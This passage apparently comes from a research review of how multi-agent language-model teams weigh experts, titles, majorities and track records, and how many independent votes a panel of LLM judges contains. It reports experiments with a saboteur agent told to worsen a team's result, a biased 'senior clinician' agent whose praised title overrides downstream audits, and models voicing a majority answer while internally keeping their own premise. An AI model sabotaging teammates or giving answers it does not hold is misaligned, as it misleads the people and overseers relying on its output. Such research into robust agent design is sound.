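Pappu and colleagues contrast their results with those of human teams, which they describe as reliably matching an expert once members know who the expert is. They did not test human groups themselves, but cite Bonner, Baumann and Dalal's *The effects of member expertise on group decision-making and performance* (2002) and papers by Philip Yetton and Preston Bottger from 1982 and 1983.

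Other work by the same psychologists supports part of this contrast. Bottger's thesis, *Group composition and performance*, used the same Moon exercise with 400 people, working alone or in 70 groups. Group members thought the people who talked most had the most influence, but influence depended mainly on expertise. In *Expertise in Group Problem-Solving* (Bonner, 2000), groups of three worked out which digits a set of letters stood for. The best member had twice the influence of each of the others, and the groups did as well as the best of three people working separately. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* found that groups of three to five needed fewer attempts than the best of an equal number of individuals.

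Even these successful groups did not simply defer, since a member with twice the influence of each of the two others still has only half the total. The code-breaking puzzle also gave them an advantage, because a member with a good idea could test it in front of everyone and the others didn't need to take it on trust. In a ranking task, it is much harder to prove that a heater belongs in 13th place.

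People do worse when they can't easily check each other's answers. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) gave 48 groups of students a survival exercise set in northern Canada. On average, the groups scored 5.5 points worse than their best member. Groups told to find their best member and improve on that person's answer did not do significantly better than groups told to collaborate. But nobody told them who the best member was, so this result doesn't contradict the claim about human teams that know their expert.

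The review *Making better decisions in groups* uses the term "equality bias" for the tendency to give everyone's opinion equal weight. Big Think's *To Protect Team Cohesion, We Treat All Opinions Equally* describes an experiment in which pairs of people had to agree on where a target was. Over 256 trials, the less accurate partner gave their own opinion too much weight and the more accurate partner gave theirs too little. Cash rewards for accuracy did not remove the bias. But another review, *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, reports that working with a weaker partner stopped being a disadvantage when pairs expressed their confidence through a non-verbal system instead of free conversation.

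People and models therefore differ less than Pappu and colleagues suggest. They suspect that training models to be helpful and agreeable makes them compromise, but they did not compare trained models with versions from before that training. Since people compromise in similar ways, models might equally have learned to do so from human writing.

### When each agent holds part of the answer

Sometimes a team should not follow any one member, because each knows something the others need. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, but the facts each member holds privately favour the right one when combined. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models.

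In one task, four agents choose whether to evacuate people over a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or up to North Hill. All four know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel. The agents don't know that their information differs.

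Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while teams with the facts split among them did so 30.1% of the time after discussion. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%. On three of the tasks, human accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between pre-discussion and full-information accuracy for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1.

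The agents' main failure was not mentioning what they knew. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 reached 80% with a less drastic procedure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the evidence and voted.

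Asking an agent to disagree was less dependable. Telling one of four agents to dissent raised accuracy from 23% to 49% with GPT-4.1 but lowered it from 89% to 31% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A designer who adds a dissenting critic would need to test it with the model in use.

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) split a map between two agents instead of a list of facts. The agents had to guide a marker through a maze on a six-by-six grid. Each saw a map with about half of the squares hidden, and both had to agree to every move. The main score was the share of the distance to the goal that their route covered. Most of the 32 models scored markedly lower when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves of the map.

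When a strong and a weak model worked together, they generally scored no higher than the strong model usually did. Their score also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. A strong opening message set how to name squares and where the route began. When GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 could still veto bad moves, but it partly copied the weaker model's looser way of describing the maze and planned only the next few steps.

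Free conversation may make it harder for a team to follow the member who knows most. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) trained models to exchange probabilities for the next move in split mazes. In one example, agent A wrongly favoured moving right. Agent B replied with an 89% probability for moving down, and A then put 99% on down. B's exact statement of confidence let A switch in one step, though this is a single example from models trained to communicate this way.

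### How confidence becomes influence

If a team doesn't know who the expert is, something else determines whom it follows. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, studied this with a model from sociology that describes how opinions change in a group. Each agent's opinion is a set of probabilities for the possible answers. After each round,

new opinion = γ × initial opinion + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × weighted average of the others' opinions]

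Here γ is the weight the agent gives its initial opinion, and α is the weight it gives its current opinion relative to the others' average. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5 initially put 90% on an answer and now puts 80% on it, while the other agents average 30%. Its new opinion is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.62, or 62%.

Under this model, the team's final opinion is a weighted average of its members' initial ones. An agent's weight in that average is its influence. If the weights were the same for every question, the designer could skip the discussion and compute the average directly. Bause and colleagues found that they change from question to question, so a discussion can in principle give more weight to whoever knows the subject. They prove that a team beats its best single member on average if

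specialisation gain + diversity > routing regret

The specialisation gain is the improvement from always following the best agent for each question instead of the best agent overall. Diversity is the benefit of averaging opinions whose errors partly cancel. Routing regret is the loss from giving weight to the wrong agents.

Suppose one agent has an average loss of 0.1 on coding questions and 0.5 on legal ones, another has 0.5 on coding and 0.1 on legal, and both kinds of question are equally common. Either agent alone averages 0.3, while following the better agent on each question would give 0.1, so the specialisation gain is 0.2. If the better agent gets 80% of the weight on each question, the regret is 0.08 and the team does better than either agent alone. If the worse agent gets 80%, the regret is 0.32 and the team does worse than either agent alone, unless diversity makes up the difference.

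In experiments with teams of five, a few agents dominated most discussions. An agent's confidence, especially relative to the other agents, best predicted its influence. Stubborn agents were also the most influential, while competence was less closely tied to influence. Confidence is a good guide only when agents are more confident on the questions they get right, and a confidently wrong agent can lead the team to adopt its answer. Teams of GPT-5.4 Mini, a newer model than any that Pappu and colleagues tested, usually beat their best member, while teams of the older Qwen2.5-72B lost to theirs more often.

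These teams concentrated influence, whereas the teams in the survival exercises spread it out. The questions were multiple choice, so again the agents could not compromise on a middle position. All five agents were also copies of one model with different instructions, so no member had a large, lasting advantage in knowledge.

### The same habit limits a saboteur

Giving one member more influence is dangerous if that member is hostile. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking for the Moon or Lost at Sea exercise and told it to make the team's result worse, while the other agents had no special information. The teams' errors rose only slightly at every team size, though there were only three runs per condition. Pappu and colleagues suggest that teams dilute a saboteur's advice by compromising, just as they dilute an expert's.

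On the Moon task, an expert's ranking has an error of about 15, a discussing team's about 25, and the worst possible ranking 112. Assuming the team would score about 25 by discussion in either case, copying the named member lowers the error by about 10 points if that member is an expert and raises it by about 87 if it is a saboteur who gives the worst ranking. By this rough estimate, copying lowers the average error only if the named member is a saboteur in fewer than about one case in ten.

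A team could avoid this trade-off if its members judged arguments on their merits. The models in the sabotage test already knew enough to rank the items reasonably well, so they may have resisted the saboteur because its ranking was plainly bad rather than because they average all the members' views. Testing a team with both an expert and a saboteur, or one in which the experimenters name the saboteur as the expert, would help distinguish these explanations.

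## Do agents defer to evidence, or to titles and majorities?

In the survival exercises, teams followed a named expert too little. In other experiments, models made the opposite mistake, dropping a correct answer because someone with a title or a majority gave a wrong one.

### The same answer from an expert, a friend or a model

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested four models on 900 yes-or-no questions covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. Each question came with a sentence reporting that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or language models had all given the same answer. The experimenters chose that answer at random, so it was right about half the time whatever its source.

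| Questions | Followed nine experts when they were wrong | Followed nine language models when they were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about as much influence as nine language models. Some answers would have matched the wrong advice anyway, because any mistake on a yes-or-no question matches it. Without advice, the models got 10 to 12% of the reading questions wrong, so advice from nine language models added only about 5 percentage points of error, while advice from nine experts added about 25.

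In another test, the models being tested saw opposite answers from one human and one language model. On reading questions, they changed their minds only 7% of the time when the human was an expert and 4% when the human was a friend. When they did change their minds, they moved towards the human in 91% of cases with an expert, but in only 40% with a friend.

Giving experts extra weight is reasonable, and the models had no way to know that the advice was random. Bajaj and Tiganj found that nine experts on the wrong side shifted Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds between yes and no towards their answer by 7.97 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. Nine language models multiplied the odds by about 40, and nine friends by about 10. By the method used earlier for conflicting answers, nine independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would justify a factor of (0.7/0.3)⁹, or about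 2,050. The weight Llama gave the experts would therefore have been roughly right for nine real experts of that accuracy who had worked separately. But in a multi-agent system, a title is often only a few words in a prompt, and the "expert" may be the same model as the other agents.

### A title inside a pipeline

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a job title that a designer might well give an agent. Five agents in sequence planned a patient's treatment. One agent added risk scores to the record, and the next applied clinical guidelines and recommended Plan A, the correct one. The experimenters had instructed the next agent, which played a senior clinician, to be biased. It dismissed the data and recommended Plan B. An auditor checked for allergies, dosing errors and similar problems, and a final agent wrote the plan.

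When the prompts for the auditor and the final agent did not mention the clinician's standing, the system chose Plan A in all ten runs. When the prompts described the clinician as highly experienced, it chose Plan B in all ten, even though those prompts also warned that authorities may be wrong.

Huang and colleagues call this failure deterministic, but ten runs cannot establish that, since a true error rate of 70% would still be compatible with the result. The auditor also had instructions to make only procedural checks, so the pipeline contained less independent judgement than one would expect from five agents. Even so, a designer who praises one agent in the hope of better output may disable the checks that come after it.

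### Following the majority

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) asked four small open-weight models 2,500 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the model received one-line answers without reasons from six invented peers, then answered again.

| The six peers | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Three right, three on different wrong answers | 15.6% | 32.7% |
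| All on the right answer | – | 51.5% |
| All on the same wrong answer | 62.9% | – |

Compared with the split group, harmful changes rose by 47 points when peers were unanimously wrong, while helpful changes rose by only 19 points when peers were unanimously right. Qu and colleagues conclude that these models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the right answer already had the most votes in the split group. A model that always adopts the most popular answer would correct all its mistakes with the split group, so unanimous right peers could not increase its corrections, while unanimous wrong peers would raise its harmful changes from 0 to 100%. Yet this model is equally easy to correct and to mislead. Qwen2.5-7B came close to this, following unanimous peers 95.5% of the time when they were wrong and 98.2% when they were right. Comparing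 the two unanimous groups directly gives 62.9% against 51.5%, a gap of 11 points. Some of that gap may exist because the questions a model first got wrong were harder.

More worryingly, the models barely distinguished right majorities from wrong ones. When a model's first answer was wrong, it switched to its peers' unanimous answer in 51.5% of cases if that answer was right, and in 56.8% if it was a different wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B, the least swayed of the four models, gave up only 18.4% of its right answers when its peers were unanimously wrong, but it also accepted only 5% of corrections when they were unanimously right.

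The models changed 25.3% of their answers even when all six peers responded only that they were unsure, so part of the instability did not depend on the peers favoring any particular answer.

Titles had a smaller effect than the number of peers on a side. Qu and colleagues labelled some peers "team leader" or "research director". Giving one peer in the split group such a label raised harmful changes from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered helpful ones from 32.7% to 30.4%. In another test, peers with titles opposed peers without them. Raising the number of titled peers from one to five made models switch to their answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. However, each added title also moved a vote to that side, so these figures combine the effects of titles and numbers.

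Prompts that asked for more thought reduced both kinds of change. Step-by-step reasoning cut harmful changes under unanimous wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made the models accept fewer corrections. Asking them to reconsider after they had seen the peers' answers cut harmful changes to 41.2% and helpful ones from 52.7% to 33.4%. (The starting figures differ slightly from the table because they include runs with titles.)

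The peers in these tests gave no reasons, but majorities also prevailed when Huang and colleagues let agents argue for several rounds about how to fix an overheating phone. Seven analysts, relying on customer reviews, wanted to slow the processor, while three engineers had found a software fault and wanted to patch it. The moderator initially favoured the patch but switched to slowing the processor in all four runs. With seven engineers and three analysts, a moderator that initially favoured the wrong fix, slowing the processor, switched to the patch in three of four runs.

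### Does a model that gives in keep its first view?

When a model switches to the majority's answer, its internal processing may or may not have changed to match. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined this in four open-weight models, using statements with an unstated middle step, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". Suppose a model answers Madrid, then switches to Rome after three scripted peers all say Rome. Nobody has mentioned Spain, but one can check whether it is still present in the model's internal processing.

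Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into the words it is disposed to produce. They recorded how often the unstated place ranked in the top 100 of the model's vocabulary, which has at least 128,000 entries, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means the unstated place ranked there no more often than the unrelated one. The table gives the scores for models that had just adopted the peers' wrong answer, with their own earlier answer either visible in the conversation or hidden.

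| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Trace of original place | Gave in, answer hidden | Trace of original place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

A model can therefore give the majority's answer while still representing a premise of its own, though almost all the cases of giving in concerned birthplaces and universities rather than capitals. As Ni and Zou stress, representing a premise is weaker than believing it. Traces of the premise appeared even when the model could not see its earlier answer, so they may come only from processing the question.

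To test whether the premise could still affect the answer, the researchers pushed the models' internal activity towards the original place. This restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for a push towards an unrelated place. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6-27B (19% against 9%) and absent in Gemma and Llama. A trace near zero is also hard to interpret, because the traces mostly disappeared even when a coordinator ordered the models to state a wrong answer and nobody had tried to persuade them.

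Given these results, unanimous agreement is a poor measure of how many agents have separately judged an answer to be right, and a system that sends only open disagreements to a human could miss the concealed ones. Reading the internal traces may not solve this. When copies of each model debated freely, a first-round vote based on the traces was no more accurate than one based on what the models said.

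The table also shows that what an agent can see affects how often it gives in. Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer from it raised its rate from 8% to 89%, although the same change lowered Llama's. The peers' arguments also mattered. When the peers named the correct country and then the wrong capital, the four models gave in only 0 to 24% of the time.

### Judging peers by their record

A track record is better evidence of expertise than a title. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their peers' track records. They showed each model five earlier questions with its peers' answers, but did not say which answers were right. They then gave it a new question with the peers' answers to it.

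In the first experiments there were two peers, one always right and one always wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained small models in the ordinary way, by rewarding correct final answers, and then gave them two stress tests. In one, the peers swapped roles on the new question, so the peer with the perfect record was wrong and the other was right. A model that relied on the record should do badly here. In the other, both peers were wrong, so the model had to work out the answer itself. Qwen2.5-3B scored as follows:

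| Task and what the peers showed | One peer right, as before | Peers swapped | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Mathematics, with reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Coding, answers only | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Coding, with reasoning | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |

Swapping the peers hurt the model's performance only slightly, so the model had learned little from their track records. This is not necessarily a fault when peers show their reasoning, since a good argument should count for more than a poor track record. But the model was not checking the arguments thoroughly either. When trained without peers, it scored 64.9% in mathematics and 63.5% in coding, so two wrong peers made it fail many questions it could have answered alone.

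It had apparently learned to choose the better of its two peers' answers, which is easier than solving the problem. Ordinary training encouraged this because one of the peers was always right.

The remedy divides the task into two stages. In the first, the model receives only the history and writes an assessment of each peer. In the second, it receives this assessment, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. In the trained version, the model also earns a reward for naming the reliable peer. When Zhou and colleagues added this reward to one-stage training, the mathematics score fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. The model had learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers instead of the history.

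In a harder test, one peer argued for the right answer and three argued persuasively for wrong ones. Two-stage prompting, with no extra training, raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 87.8% to 98.9% on 90 MMLU-Pro questions. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the peers were ordinary models answering normally, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.6% when it was given only their answers.

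Models that use a peer's track record do worse when the trusted peer fails. The next table gives results on 40 GPQA science questions, each worth 2.5 points. The peers showed only their answers.

| Model | Alone | With record, trusted peer right | With record, trusted peer wrong | With record, all peers wrong | Without record, all peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 72.5% |
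| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% | 45.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 77.5% |

Using the record raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 7.5 points over working alone when the trusted peer was right, and lowered it by 55 when the peer was wrong. At those rates, the record improves the score overall only if the trusted peer is right on more than about 88% of questions. A hostile agent could also behave well for a while to earn trust. Zhou and colleagues gave each model its own independent reasoning as an extra input. With all peers wrong, this raised Gemini's score from 35% to 55%, still far below the 90% it achieved alone.

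How much a record helps also depends on how well the agent can judge it. The larger models that Zhou and colleagues checked identified the reliable peer 85 to 100% of the time. On GPQA, two small Qwen models did so only 40 to 53% of the time, where chance is 25%. The agents that most need help may therefore be the worst at choosing whom to ask, unless the system tells them which past answers were correct.

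### Why teams defer both too little and too much

Pappu and colleagues tested deference to experts who were right, so any failure to follow them counted as too little deference. Many of the tests above counted following advice as too much deference, because the advisers were wrong. A model that gives advice the same weight whether it is right or wrong will fail both kinds of test.

How far an agent seems to defer to an expert may depend on the form of the answer. Suppose an agent gives the expert's view a weight of 0.6. If it ranks a heater 8th and the expert ranks it 13th, it moves the heater to 11th and seems to have deferred too little. On a yes-or-no question, the same weight leads it to choose the expert's answer, so it seems to have deferred completely. This could explain why naming the expert helped on most of the single-answer tests but hardly at all on the Moon rankings, though neither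 set of experiments tested the same models on the same problem in both forms.

Open discussion may also matter. Scripted peers never change their positions, but the experts in the ranking teams often conceded, which left their teammates with less to follow. Discussion cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the teams that improved on the single-answer tests also discussed.

Knowledge does not guarantee influence either. The experts in the ranking teams had the reasoning behind the answer key and still lost influence. In Bajaj and Tiganj's study, a title alone was enough to mislead the models. Reasons do help, however. In Zhou and colleagues' first experiments, Qwen scored higher when shown its peers' reasoning, whether one peer was right or both were wrong.

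Researchers have tested the effects of titles, visible reasons and seeing one's own earlier answer by varying each while keeping the questions the same. They have not isolated the effects of answer format or open discussion. Bajaj and Tiganj, like Pappu and colleagues, suspect that training models to be cooperative makes them defer, but neither team had versions of the models from before that training to compare.

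### What developers tell their models

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, in January 2026 and uses it in training. It lists three "principals" whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products. An agent in none of these roles can therefore offer information, but its orders carry no weight of their own.

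OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers or users, and that each has a level of authority. An early version of the spec, quoted in *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, ranked tools below users and told models to treat instructions inside quoted text or tool outputs as information rather than orders. Messages from other agents often arrive in one of those forms.

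These rules deal with authority, but most of the experiments concern expertise. A peer that says "I choose (C)" isn't giving an order, so a model can switch from a correct answer to C without breaking the chain of command. In the clinical pipeline, however, the praise for the senior clinician was in the agents' own prompts, where a developer's instructions normally go. Respect for the chain of command could therefore have made that failure more likely.

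The constitution has a more relevant honesty rule, that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. An agent that repeated a majority's answer while believing another would break this rule. However, Ni and Zou's traces do not show what the agents believed, and their study included no Claude models. Pappu and colleagues did use Claude in their ranking teams, but it was a 2024 version that predates the constitution.

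Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5-mini resisted wrong peers fairly well. Without a record, it scored 77.5% when every peer was wrong, compared with 82.5% alone. Zhou and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether the *Model Spec* contributed to this resistance.

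## How many independent opinions does a panel of models contain?

When several peers all disagree with an agent and agree with one another, whether the agent should defer depends on how many independent judgements their agreement represents. A designer who follows the majority of a panel of judges or verifiers has the same problem. The case for majorities goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, whose 1785 jury theorem gives conditions under which a group is far more reliable than its members.

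The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives two conditions. First, all voters have the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half. Second, they are right or wrong independently, so learning that one voter was right doesn't change the probability that another was. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

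Suppose nine judges are each right 68% of the time and their errors are independent. The probability that at least five are right is

(126 × 0.68⁵ × 0.32⁴) + (84 × 0.68⁶ × 0.32³) + (36 × 0.68⁷ × 0.32²) + (9 × 0.68⁸ × 0.32) + 0.68⁹ ≈ 0.87

Three such judges would be right 76% of the time by majority, and 25 of them 97%.

Judges who never communicate are not necessarily independent, because they may read the same misleading evidence and make the same mistake. Suppose 80 questions in 100 are clear, and each judge gets 80% of those right. The other 20 are misleading, and each judge gets only 20% of those right. Each judge is then right 68% of the time, and the votes are independent within each kind of question. A majority of nine gets 98% of the clear questions right but only 2% of the misleading ones, or 79% overall. If the votes were independent across all questions, nine judges who were each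 right 68% of the time would reach 87%. Adding more judges makes the panel more likely to fail on the misleading questions, so its accuracy never passes 80%.

The two conditions conflict here. The votes are independent only if one looks at each kind of question separately, and the judges are usually wrong on the misleading kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this conflict so general that it rejects the theorem's conclusion that very large groups become infallible, though larger groups may well be more reliable.

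### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians have a standard way to express how much correlation costs, which goes back to Leslie Kish's work in the 1960s. Give each judge a 1 for a wrong answer and a 0 for a right one, and average these scores over the k judges on the panel. Suppose each judge's score has variance v, and the scores of any two judges have correlation r. The sum of the scores then contains k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of rv. Dividing by k² gives

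variance of the average = v × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

For n independent judges, the variance would be v/n. The number of independent judges whose average varies as much as the panel's is therefore

effective number of votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

A panel of nine has nine effective votes if r is 0 and one if r is 1. If r is 0.391, it has 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The result approaches 1/r as the panel grows, so at this correlation a panel of any size has fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

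| Judges, with r = 0.391 | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 32 | 2.44 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

The formula is exact only when the judges' errors have equal variance, which in practice means similar accuracy. It also describes the variance of an average, and a majority vote is not an average. Two panels can have the same effective number of votes and very different majorities, as these invented panels of three judges show:

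| Result on 100 two-option questions | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges right | 60 | 50 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly two wrong | 30 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 60% | 80% |

If the errors fall evenly on the three judges, every judge on both panels is right on 70 questions, and any two judges on the same panel are both wrong on 20. Both panels therefore have an error correlation of 0.52, which gives 1.47 effective votes. Yet panel A does worse than any of its members and panel B does better, because the majority is wrong only when at least two judges err on the same question. A lone error doesn't change the majority's answer from right to wrong, and a third error on a question adds no further mistake to the panel's total.

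A unanimous vote is also stronger evidence from panel A than from panel B. When the judges agree, the odds that they are right are 60 to 10 (6 to 1) for panel A and 50 to 20 (2.5 to 1) for panel B. The agent in the earlier example is right 90% of the time, so its odds are 9 to 1. If its errors are independent of the other judges' errors, it should give way when three independent 70% agents all oppose it, but keep its answer when either of these panels unanimously opposes it.

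### Nine judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these quantities for real models. The test items come from ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each item. In two of its datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge chooses which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between two observations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among items with low, medium and high human disagreement, and counted the most common human label as correct.

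The panel of judges had two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), two Llama 4 models from Meta, and one model each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model answered alone.

For comparison, Kohli simulated a panel whose judges had the same individual weaknesses but voted independently. Kohli first estimated how often each judge gave each label when a given label was correct, separately for the three levels of human disagreement. The simulation then drew nine votes independently at those rates, 10,000 times per item, and took the majority each time.

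| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The real panel scored 22 points lower than the simulated one on MNLI, 14 lower on SNLI and 8 lower on AlphaNLI. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000, which is fewer than the 11 items where a fixed rule had to break a tied vote.

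The simulated panel's 94% on MNLI is higher than the 87% from Condorcet's theorem, although individual judges are right about 68% of the time in both cases. Most of the difference comes from MNLI's third label, which lets wrong votes split between two labels. A panel of nine independent judges who are each right 68% of the time, and who otherwise pick one of the two wrong labels at random, would be right about 95% of the time.

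On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with 68% accuracy would all be right on about 31 items and, most likely, would not all be wrong on any. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and 90.9% of those labels were correct, compared with 63.1% when at least one judge dissented. Unanimity is therefore useful evidence, and a split vote is a reasonable signal for asking a human. But one in eleven unanimous labels was wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 expected if the judges were independent.

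When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or added randomness to the answers, the effective number of votes on MNLI stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. But asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

A much larger panel of newer models did not help either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave the same three tasks to 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. By the same formula, the panel had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. It beat the best single judge only on SNLI (86.5% to 85.3%) and scored lower on MNLI (68.6% to 72.0%) and AlphaNLI (93.0% to 93.5%).

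### How much of this is due to the questions?

People often disagree about the items in ChaosNLI, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items with the most human disagreement. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the people had chosen the label that counted as correct. So some apparent shared errors are minority readings that many people also hold.

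Ambiguity is not the whole explanation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the judges still had only 2.67 effective votes.

Human labels are a better standard of comparison than perfect independence. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and estimated that they were worth 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The panel of models had only nine members, and for nine people the formula gives about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9.

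For any given item, these human labels are independent by construction, so they are correlated only because some items are harder than others, as in the example with clear and misleading questions. Labels from real people with consistent habits might be more correlated. A panel of nine could therefore hardly have reached nine effective votes on these items, and 3.9 to 5.5 is a more realistic target. The models reached between 40% and 64% of that target.

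The simulated panel probably exaggerates what independent judges could achieve, because it treats all items within a level of human disagreement as equally difficult, though some must be much more misleading than others. On MNLI, difficulty explained 6.8% of the shortfall with three levels and 13.5% with ten. With ten levels, it explained up to a third on the other datasets. A finer measure of difficulty might explain more. Li and colleagues make a similar point about their own panel, where all 32 judges were wrong on 38 MNLI items. Differences in difficulty can produce such clusters of errors, so we can't tell from the clusters alone why models share mistakes.

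Li and colleagues also show that the number of independent opinions in a panel depends on what the panel is for. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a researcher may want the panel's votes to reproduce that split instead of only identifying the most common label. By this standard, 32 judges came as close to the human distribution as 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. These figures are somewhat higher than the ones for right and wrong answers, but still far below 32.

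A test with clearer answers gave a similar correlation. Kohli had the original nine judges compare 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better. The mean correlation was 0.44, which gives 1.99 effective votes. The panel scored 92.7%, the best judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) 95.5% and the simulated independent panel 99.5%. The judges therefore share errors even when the answers are clearer, not only on sentences that people read in different ways. Shared errors reduced accuracy less here because the judges made fewer errors overall.

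### Can a weighted vote do better?

If some judges are better than others or repeat one another's mistakes, a weighted vote might recover some of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried three established methods and concluded that the stable ones close at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

The simplest method weights each judge by its accuracy on other items with known answers. It raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2% and changed nothing on the other three datasets. The effect was small because the judges' individual scores are similar. On MNLI they range from 64.4% to 71.8%, so the five least accurate judges have a combined weight of 3.30, and the four most accurate have 2.78. The weights can therefore never overturn a five-to-four majority. They can settle ties among three labels but do little else, so this hardly tested whether unequal weights can help.

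Another method, Dawid-Skene, estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement among the judges, without using correct answers. It produced the 11% by raising accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, but it lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. Because the method learns from agreement, it is less reliable when judges make the same mistakes.

The third method takes account of which judges' errors overlap. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, raising the score to 94.1%, but lowered the score on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli left it out of the 11% figure because it was so unstable.

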